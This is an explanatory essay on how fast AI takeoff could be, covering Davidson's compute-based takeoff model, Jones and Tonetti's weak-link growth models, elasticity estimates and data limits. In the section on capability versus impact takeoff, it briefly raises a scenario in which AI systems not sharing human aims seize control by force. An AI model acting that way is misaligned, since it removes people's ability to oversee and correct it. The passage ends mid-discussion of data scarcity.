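# Limits other than computing power on how fast AI takes off after it arrives

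## Why compute-based forecasts tie early arrival to fast takeoff

In writing about the future of AI, *takeoff* means the period between AI that could automate a substantial share of the world's mental work and AI that could automate all of it. Its length matters regardless of when it starts, because a short takeoff leaves less time for people to react to warning signs and for the technology to spread beyond the few organizations that build it first.

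The most detailed forecasts of takeoff start from computing power, or *compute*. Developers train a modern AI system by running a learning algorithm over a great deal of data, adjusting the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of calculation), and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable systems. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually known as Bio Anchors, builds on that pattern. It uses comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and then when someone could afford them.

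Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended the method from forecasting when advanced AI arrives to forecasting how long takeoff lasts. The report, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), remains the fullest statement of the compute-based view. Its central result is that the less compute advanced AI needs, the earlier it arrives and the faster takeoff goes. The calculation uses chips, algorithms and money. It gives little or no attention to most other factors, including data, physical experiments, factories, law and the habits of organizations, though these could change the result.

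### What counts as automation

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or many narrower ones working together. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of the study, defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes much of a plumber's work, such as interpreting what a leak looks and sounds like, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not the physical labor.

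To define AI that can do, say, 20% of cognitive tasks, Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. That value is the total pay people earned while doing the task, as a share of the total pay for all cognitive tasks.

AI can *readily perform* a task if organizations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and rearranging their workflows, and could finish within a year of making it a priority. They don't have to have actually done it. To *readily automate* a task, there must also be enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace every human who does the task. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost none of them if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

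Takeoff then runs from the moment AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the moment it could readily automate 100%. Davidson concedes that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, while by 50% the transformation could be well under way. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to pay for labor, so AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

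The one-year condition also builds some of the difficulty of adopting AI into the definition. Jobs are bundles of interlocking tasks, and most workplaces are organized for one person with the full context to do all of them. If an AI could take over a fifth of such a job only after years of reorganization, it does not count as *readily* able to do that fifth. An AI that could start work with little reorganization may need to be nearly good enough to do the entire job. Difficulty with partial automation therefore pushes the 20% milestone closer to AGI, which shortens the measured takeoff in this framework.

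### From compute to years

The model rests on a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms let developers train the same system with half the arithmetic, every FLOP is worth two. Three things multiply together to give the size of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

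"Software" here is the quality of the training algorithms, and FLOP per dollar is the quality of the hardware for its price. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. The other ingredient is the *effective FLOP gap*: the effective compute that training AGI would take, divided by the smaller amount that would produce AI readily able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks. It is convenient to state the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Takeoff time is then distance over speed:

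takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ yearly growth of effective compute

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He says the evidence is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of its predecessor GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about 5 orders of magnitude. Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating very far, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which he thinks is enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so this suggests 2 orders of magnitude. The gap could also exceed 5 orders of magnitude if AI can learn 20% of tasks from practice problems that take seconds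 but the rest only from problems that take a month.

One weakness of the brain comparison, which Davidson himself points out, is that it treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI is far better suited to some tasks than to others. An AI system could therefore automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, offers a historical parallel. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with machines that brought nobody close to automating everything. So the estimated gap between automating a fifth of the work and automating all of it is a judgment, which makes every figure for takeoff length uncertain too.

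The speed comes from a calculation that at first ignores any help from AI itself. Davidson assumes that at some point investors and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. From then on, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years, and faster later on. Software doubles every 2.2 years. Together these give growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. For a while, developers can also devote a growing fraction of the world's chips to a single training run, which raises the total to about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

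If the gap is 4 orders of magnitude and raising the fraction covers 1 of them, the remaining 3 take about 8 years at 0.4 a year. If the gap is 2, raising the fraction still covers 1, and the other takes 2 to 3 years. Halving the gap cuts the time by roughly two thirds because raising the fraction, which is the quick part, covers the same amount in both cases.

The 8-year figure assumes that AI does nothing to speed up its own development. Davidson's larger simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, drops that assumption. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains how it combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a public version where anyone can try their own numbers. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and uses it to determine the share of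 tasks AI can automate. AI then does that share of the work in chip design, algorithm research and the wider economy, under a formula that lets the tasks it cannot yet do hold back the rest. Research speeds up, output grows, more money goes into the next training run, and the loop repeats.

A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens the best-guess takeoff from 8 years to about 12. Adding AI's automation of research and production then shortens it to about 5 years. Letting all the inputs vary, instead of fixing each at its best guess, gives a median of about 3 years.

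### Why an easy AGI means a short takeoff

The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AGI. Davidson gives two reasons why a low requirement should make takeoff fast as well as early.

The compute required for AGI limits the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI. AI that can do 20% of tasks lies somewhere between existing systems and AGI, so the gap cannot be larger than the one between existing systems and AGI. When he wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. His median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 12 orders of magnitude more. He also doubted that a run 300 times larger than the largest so far would produce AI that could do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to about 9 orders of magnitude.

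A ceiling of 9 orders of magnitude barely constrains a gap that he already puts at 4. The ceiling substantially limits the length of takeoff only if training AGI takes relatively little compute. If AGI took 10³¹ FLOP, the same subtraction would leave a ceiling of about 4 orders of magnitude, and at 10³⁰ only 3. He would then move the 20% milestone down somewhat, which would loosen the ceiling a little.

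The other reason is that developers can enlarge training runs by using a larger fraction of the world's chips. In 2023 the largest training run used such a small fraction that developers had room to raise it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Davidson expected that room to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030 as training runs grew. Raising the fraction is the fastest way to enlarge a training run because developers can buy or rent existing chips instead of waiting for new factories or discoveries. If AGI is easy, the takeoff begins while most of that room is still unused. If the gap is also small, developers could cross most of it by spending more on one run. This is the main way the model produces takeoffs of less than a year without a sudden leap in the underlying technology.

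The same logic makes a slow takeoff hard to get. If AI short of AGI already earned tens of trillions of dollars a year and the training requirement were not extreme, AGI probably would not take decades more. Earnings on that scale would attract investment and speed up research, so training runs would soon reach the requirement. Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless training AGI with 2020 algorithms would have taken at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

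Early arrival goes with fast takeoff when the difficulty of training AGI varies, but the link reverses when that difficulty is fixed. In that case, a wider gap between the compute needed for AI that can do useful research and the compute needed for AGI means that the useful AI arrives sooner, helps for longer, and brings AGI forward. In Davidson's simulations, a takeoff two years shorter then goes with AGI arriving three years later. Knowing that takeoff will be fast is therefore not enough to conclude that it will be early.

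### The two simulations

To see what his uncertainty implied, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. He then repeated it with a much lower distribution for the training requirement.

| | Median training requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median training requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, median | 2043 | 2034 |
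| Takeoff in years, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Takeoff in years, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Takeoff in years, 80th percentile | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Takeoff in years, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Takeoff in years for AI research tasks only, median | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The takeoff figures cover only the simulations in which AI reaches full automation before 2100. Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. The 90th-percentile takeoff shortens more, from over twelve years to just over six.

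Davidson built some of the link between early arrival and fast takeoff into the inputs. He made simulations with a low training requirement more likely to have a small gap and fast growth in investment, because he reasoned that expensive forms of training would raise the cost of AGI more than the cost of partial automation, and that spending grows more easily from a low base. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they mean the simulations only show how strong the link becomes if one accepts his reasoning, and are not separate evidence for it.

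The other is the bottom row, which measures the time from when AI could automate 20% of research on chips and algorithms to when it could automate all of it. The median falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7, and at the fast end the relation reverses slightly, with the 10th percentile rising from 1.6 years to 1.7. AGI that needs little compute arrives when there are fewer chips to run it on, which may partly explain this. Davidson notes that at very low requirements there may be too few copies to speed up research much. The tie between early arrival and fast takeoff is much looser for AI research than for the economy at large.

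All these dates come from a 2023 forecast. In the earliest one percent of the model's cases, full automation arrived by late 2024 or 2025, which did not happen. The median dates, however, look too late. Davidson thought AGI by 2030 unlikely, and he deliberately assumed slow progress in algorithms, with a doubling every two and a half years, when most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate that effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year over the preceding decade, with half of that growth coming from higher spending. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published later by the research group Forethought, gives about the same rate for recent years. The simple calculation above used a slower rate of 0.4 to 0.7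 orders of magnitude a year.

At 1 order of magnitude a year, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes four years to cross, rather than the eight in the simple calculation, even without help from AI. Spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate because budgets and chip supply are limited, so four years may be too short for a takeoff that begins late. Still, rerunning the model at the end of 2026 with the same training requirement and up-to-date growth rates would give dates earlier than 2043. The argument linking early arrival to fast takeoff does not depend on the particular years.

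### What AI could do and what it does

Everything so far concerns *capability takeoff*, which measures what AI could do if organizations put it to use. *Impact takeoff* measures what AI actually does in the economy and the world. Under the definition of "readily", AI that could automate every cognitive task within a year of a serious effort has completed the capability takeoff, even if no firm has made that effort.

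AI's impact is easier to observe than its capability, because impact shows up in economic statistics. The *Takeoff speeds report* proposes measuring takeoff in impact as the time world output growth takes to rise from 5% a year, somewhat above the recent 3%, to 20%. Impact is also harder to predict, because forecasting it requires a forecast of capability plus assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into organizations. Davidson thought impact was probably more important, but he trusted his model more on capability.

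In the median simulation of Davidson's model, five years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks, world output is doubling every 8.4 years. One year before, it is doubling every 0.7 years. The most recent actual doubling took roughly two decades. Davidson notes that the simulated growth rates are very probably too high, because the model assumes AI is put to work as soon as it can do a task.

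Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces and ease only gradually, decades of slow change could follow a capability takeoff of a year or two. If these barriers keep out weak AI but not strong AI, most of the impact could arrive suddenly, making impact takeoff the faster of the two. In the extreme case, which Davidson takes seriously, AI has little economic effect until systems that do not share human aims seize control by force.

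He leaned towards slow impact for AI that does what its developers intend. In the companion post, he guessed that it would take about 3 years to go from AI that *could* do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and about 10 years to go from AI that *does* 20% of economic tasks to AI that does more than 95%. His reasons were that new technology is usually slow to affect growth, that the workers and organizations AI would replace would resist it, and that people would be reluctant to hand decisions to machines. He called this a weak expectation, and he did not use a model to estimate the ten years.

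He makes an exception for AI research, where he expects impact to follow capability closely. Laboratories know their own work best, have no customers to win over when they automate it, and gain a great deal from doing so. The exception matters greatly to the compute-based view because the feedback that shortens the takeoff runs mainly through research on algorithms and chips. If laboratories adopt AI without delay, its capability can advance quickly while the rest of the economy has barely begun to use it.

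### The omissions the forecast admits

Davidson lists the limitations of his framework and which way each might push the result. The whole framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that progress in algorithms only reduces that amount. It doesn't account for the possibility that AGI needs a different kind of idea altogether.

The model's inputs are compute and software. The most prominent omission is data, which includes the examples an AI learns from and the *environments*, simulated or real, in which it practices. Davidson suggests that a fuller framework would have a combined gap, which developers could cross with more compute or better data. Including data could make takeoff faster or slower, depending on how quickly the supply of data can grow. Money and AI labor, which help enlarge training runs, can also produce more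 data. But compute had already been growing rapidly for years before the takeoff, while the stock of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

The model also has no lag between building an AI and using it. A lag would delay early systems' contribution to research, and so delay AGI. But if the lag were longer for weak systems than for strong ones, it could shorten some measures of takeoff. Davidson expects lags to be short in AI research and chip production because neither deals directly with the public.

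In the model, when AI takes over 20% of tasks, the people who did them move instantly to the other 80%, with no unemployment or retraining. This is close to the truth when AI takes over part of a job and the worker carries on with the rest. It is wrong when AI replaces whole occupations, and in those cases the model has too many people helping to improve AI too soon.

The model also sets investment by a rule of thumb. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, the world "wakes up" and spending grows faster, at a rate Davidson chose by looking at past booms such as wartime munitions production. Firms in the model invest without considering whether the next training run will pay for itself. If AI companies capture little of the value they create, this investment may not happen.

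The model represents physical equipment in a simplified way, by assigning a fixed share of tasks to machines and buildings, which no amount of thinking can replace. With unlimited AGI and no additional equipment, world output would rise about sixfold according to the summary and about fourfold according to the full report. Davidson calls his setting a wild guess. The corresponding figure for hardware research is about a hundredfold, so in the model, equipment limits the research that drives the takeoff much less than it limits the economy.

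He then adjusted the results by eye. He lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, but added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI capability that the smooth model cannot represent. The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which moves from 2.9 years to 3, but the 10th percentile falls from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th rises from 12.5 years to 20.

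The 30% correction to capability takeoff is small, coming to about ten months on a median of 2.9 years. Davidson attributes it to lags in using AI for AI research, the time displaced workers need to move to other work, and the labor of building AI systems, such as gathering data. It allows for ordinary testing and staged releases, but not for unusually large efforts to slow down, such as holding a system back for more than six months for fear of catastrophe. It also excludes the years that hospitals, banks or ministries might take to adopt AI. Those fall under a separate measure of takeoff, for which he offered only a rough guess of ten years.

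## How one slow task can hold back the whole economy

Even if every firm adopted AI the day it became available, the economy might still lag behind it, because total output would depend on the tasks AI could not do. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks or *weak links*. Shortages of data, laboratory time, factories or official permission hold back output in this way.

Davidson's model already includes weak links, so the dispute is over how much they limit growth. The best-known argument that they limit it strongly comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. American growth has stayed at about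 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet.

### Why infinite output of some tasks is not enough

Economists usually model weak links with a formula that has *constant elasticity of substitution*. It combines the output of many tasks into a total, Y:

Y = (a₁y₁^ρ + a₂y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, the a's are weights that add up to one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If the price of a task falls by 1% relative to the others, firms use σ% more of it relative to the others.

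When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and a number raised to a negative power shrinks toward zero as the number grows. A task in infinite supply therefore drops out of the sum, and output stays finite, limited by the other tasks. If two tasks have equal weights and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. With one unit of each task, output is 1. Ten units of the first task raise output to about 1.8, and an infinite amount raises it only to 2. The average speed of a trip follows the same arithmetic. If a trip has two legs of equal length, travelled at the same speed, making one leg instantaneous halves the travel time and so only doubles the average speed.

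When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, output depends only on the scarcest task, and doing more of any other task adds nothing. When it is one or higher, an infinite amount of a single task is enough to make total output infinite. When it is below one and a task gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so its share of spending falls and the share spent on tasks that are still scarce rises.

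Davidson has a rule of thumb for what automation does to output in such an economy. Suppose people do every task, AI takes over a share x of them, and the displaced workers spread out over the rest. Each remaining task then has 1/(1 − x) times as many workers. If AI just keeps pace with them, output rises by the same multiple. If AI supplies its tasks without limit, output rises by a multiple of

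(1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

Davidson's setting corresponds to an elasticity of about two thirds, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of all tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating 90% by between 10 and 1,000. Output stays finite as long as any task is left to automate, but its ceiling rises steeply as the remaining share shrinks.

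This rule assumes workers can move to wherever they are scarce, and it leaves out equipment. Davidson's sixfold guess for unlimited AGI instead covers the case in which machines and buildings are the bottleneck.

### What infinite software would be worth

In a talk on May 1, 2026, Jones asked what would happen if the United States had infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and his answer was that the country would be just 2% richer. The reasoning comes from a working paper he wrote with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Suppose some group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that an infinite supply of those tasks would multiply output by

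(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When s is 2%, the gain is 2% only if the elasticity is 0.5. At the paper's main setting of 0.3, the gain is slightly under 1%.

Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and they calculate that GDP would rise by just under a fifth if AI made half of that labor infinitely productive. The published version of Jones's essay treats cognitive labor as half of all inputs and gets a rise of 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). With that share, the formula gives 19% only if the elasticity is about 0.2.

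The choice of elasticity matters more as the automated share grows. The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| Elasticity of substitution | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite cognitive labor (a third of GDP) | Infinite labor of every kind (two thirds of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 200% |
| 0.67 | 4% | 125% | 800% |

All these figures hold everything else fixed, which in effect assumes that the replaced office staff produce nothing afterward. Under Davidson's rule, these workers move to other work. If they could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already there, the gain from infinite cognitive labor at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% rather than 19%.

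The difference grows as AI takes over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at 95% of tasks. With the elasticity of substitution they use, output rises 3.6-fold if the labor on each remaining task stays the same. If people had been doing all the tasks and the whole workforce then moved to the remaining 5%, output would rise about 72-fold. The smaller numbers describe AI's immediate effect, before workers have retrained and firms have built more equipment.

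### How low the elasticity is

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute equipment for labor, which almost always find an elasticity below one. One review of these studies estimates an average of 0.3, and more recent studies find between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines. Firms have less room to adjust when the division of tasks is fixed, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

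They also note that the share of American private business income going to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one would produce such a decline.

The evidence favors a number below one but is too weak to choose between 0.3 and 0.67. Jones has used different values. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, which they trace to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they mention other estimates above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 0.5 to 0.67 as the usual range in models of AI-driven growth, including Davidson's.

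The uncertainty is much greater for AI research. The same paper notes that estimates of how well computing power can replace researchers' labor range from not at all to easily. Davidson's short takeoffs depend on AI speeding up research, so this elasticity, the least certain one, also matters most for how fast AI's capabilities grow.

### What past automation did for growth

Jones and Tonetti wanted to base their forecast on history, so they first estimated how much of past American growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people do.

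They measure this with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more equipment cannot explain:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers everything unrelated to automation, including people getting better at their tasks. In private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year, while labor's effective contribution, a related measure, grew by 2.3% a year. Some of that 2.3% came from people concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. Machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, which at an elasticity of 0.3 accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4%. Subtracting this from 2.3% leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so automation must account for essentially all of the 1.2% productivity growth. Since capital receives 35% of income,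 machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

According to the model, at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after that year. Improving the machines that do a fixed set of tasks soon adds little growth, because the slower tasks limit total output.

To make this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People are slow at arithmetic, for example, so it used to take a lot of labor and was a natural task to automate. If the assumption is wrong, the baseline could be larger and automation's contribution smaller.

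Jones and Tonetti also needed the share of tasks that firms had automated in each decade, which no official statistics record. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry had always needed, then estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business, the estimated share rose from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. In their robustness checks, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate cuts the minimum advantage of machines over people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the baseline could then explain almost all productivity growth. The historical finding therefore depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates, and Jones and Tonetti have not yet calculated margins of error for them.

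### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then use their model to simulate the future. Their model builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which bottlenecks could restrain growth but full automation of both production and research could make it explode. The new version adds a feedback loop in which output funds research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including those in research.

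One simulation assumes that the pattern of private business since 1950 continues. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means that the equations no longer describe anything possible.

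In both cases, long-run growth depends on whether people must always do some tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. The 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the slower simulation, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years.

The strength of the feedback loop comes down to one number, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

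loop strength ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

If the loop's strength is above 1, growth eventually explodes, even with a constant population. The strength is about 1 for private business, or (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) ÷ 3%, and about 2 for computers. Even at 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, because the weak links hold the loop back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

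*Past Automation and Future AI* warns that its numbers may change, and they have changed a great deal. In January 2026, the paper put output only 4% above trend by 2040. In February, according to Balsinde's seminar summary (2026), full automation in the paper's model led to infinite income in about two centuries. The March version, numbered 0.4, added the simulation based on computers, and the explosion moved to before 2060. By May, Jones was calling that simulation "Moore's Law everywhere", after the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip, and growth in it reached 13% by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical response by the blogger Bayesian Investor, gives the elasticity in the newer work as 0.2. A lower elasticity alone would weaken the loop, so other inputs must have changed too.

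Growth can also be very fast in the near term despite weak links. Korinek and colleagues describe an extreme scenario, again with an elasticity below one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. They don't assign the scenario a probability. The growth comes from AI taking over so much work so quickly. Faster research contributes almost nothing, partly because physical tasks hold research back and partly because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The slow results in Jones and Tonetti therefore depend on AI taking over tasks gradually as well as on a low elasticity.

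AI could become dangerous quickly even if its economic benefits arrive slowly. Jones notes that when an economy is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system.

### Ways around the weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it is a good guide to AI. He writes that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

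His first complaint is that the model has a single stock of ideas improving every task according to a fixed pattern, when inventors have strong reasons to work on scarce tasks because those command high prices. This follows from the weak-link logic itself, since the more a bottleneck limits output, the more a way around it is worth. But inventors had the same reasons in the past, and the historical automation rate of about 2% a year already reflects their efforts. For directed innovation to change the forecast, AI would have to make research spending more effective on hard tasks than it used to be, which is plausible but unproven.

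Coey also suggests treating AI as a growing stock of digital workers. Slow improvement in human labor is the main limit on growth in the model, and investment could expand a digital workforce much faster. But machines in the model already accumulate through investment, so adding digital workers changes little unless they are also more versatile. Jones and Tonetti order tasks from easiest to hardest for machines, and automation advances gradually through that order. An AI that could learn any remote job would take over a large share of the tasks at once.

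That would still leave physical work. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. But if energy became the weak link, the elasticity would still determine how much an energy shortage held back output, although people can build power plants faster than they can raise and train more people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which AI automates cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work only after 92. The gap is so long because the example assumes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing power and that the supply of computing power grows by 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23.

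Some human tasks might remain for other reasons. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the final weak link could be checking AI's work, and argues that even if AI did 99% of the execution, the last 1% of human oversight would prevent runaway growth. It would, but the ceiling on output could be very high. By Davidson's rule, with unlimited AI and everyone working on the last 1%, output would be about 700 times higher at an elasticity of 0.3. A permanent bottleneck that small would matter in the distant future but would hardly affect whether the next few decades are transformative.

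Coey's remaining doubts are about the numbers taken from history, including the one for how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Jones and Tonetti set this number at −2, which means ideas get much harder to find as they accumulate. Coey thinks AI might ease this by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Raising the number to −1 would lift the loop strength in the slower simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, well past the threshold for an explosion. This would affect the eventual outcome more than it would affect the next few decades, because the explosion takes a long time even at a strength of 2.

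Coey also objects that the model has no separate category for ideas that improve AI, so it cannot represent AI speeding up its own development. He offers no model of his own and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which advances in one field help others and growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation proceeds fast enough.

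### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Better AI alone will not settle that disagreement, and data on spending, pay and jobs would be more useful than another benchmark.

If weak links strongly limit output, the share of GDP spent on any given set of automated tasks should fall as AI makes them cheaper, as it did for computers. Total spending on AI could still rise as AI takes on new tasks. To test for this effect, economists would need to follow the same tasks over time, such as translation or routine coding, and see whether firms' use of them rises enough to offset the fall in price. If it does, the elasticity is at least one for those tasks, and the case for slow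 growth is much weaker.

Pay offers another test. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that automating part of a job can raise workers' income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Radiology fits this so far. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more of them and they earn more. Decades of rising pay in jobs like this would suggest that the last tasks are hard to automate. If pay rose for a few years and then collapsed as AI learned the rest of the job, Coey's view would look more plausible.

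Overall growth would help to distinguish the fast simulation from the slow one, since their growth rates differ by several percentage points from 2030 onwards. But we could not tell from growth whether some tasks will always need people, because in the slow simulation that makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years.

It would be most useful to measure the automation rate itself by surveying what firms do, rather than relying on ChatGPT's estimates. Those estimates are about 2% of remaining human tasks a year for private business and about 4% for the computer industry. The two simulations start from roughly these rates, which then rise over time. Surveys would show which starting rate is closer to that of the whole economy, and how quickly the rate is rising. It would also matter which tasks were being automated. Jones's example of a task that is hard to automate is driving, where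 more than twenty years have passed since the 2005 driverless-car race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If AI began to automate comparably hard tasks in two or three years each, history would be a poor guide to how long the remaining ones will take.

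## Data: where AI can learn quickly and where it cannot

How long AI takes to learn a task depends partly on the data available, and more computing power does not supply missing data. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, and a computer can test new code within seconds. Few people have written down how they calm an angry customer or find a hidden leak, and it takes longer to find out whether an attempt at either has succeeded.

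Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then train it on examples of people doing tasks. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts each practice task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever succeeded. This works only if there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded, such as running tests on a program the model wrote.

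The amount of training text has to grow along with compute. Under the usual rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or piece of a word, about 0.8 English words on average.) Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a run with 100 times the compute should have ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Closing Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude with larger training runs alone would take about 100 times as much text, though better algorithms would close part of the gap.

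### When the text runs out

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. They take that date from an earlier forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which compares the supply of public human-written text with the amount developers use.

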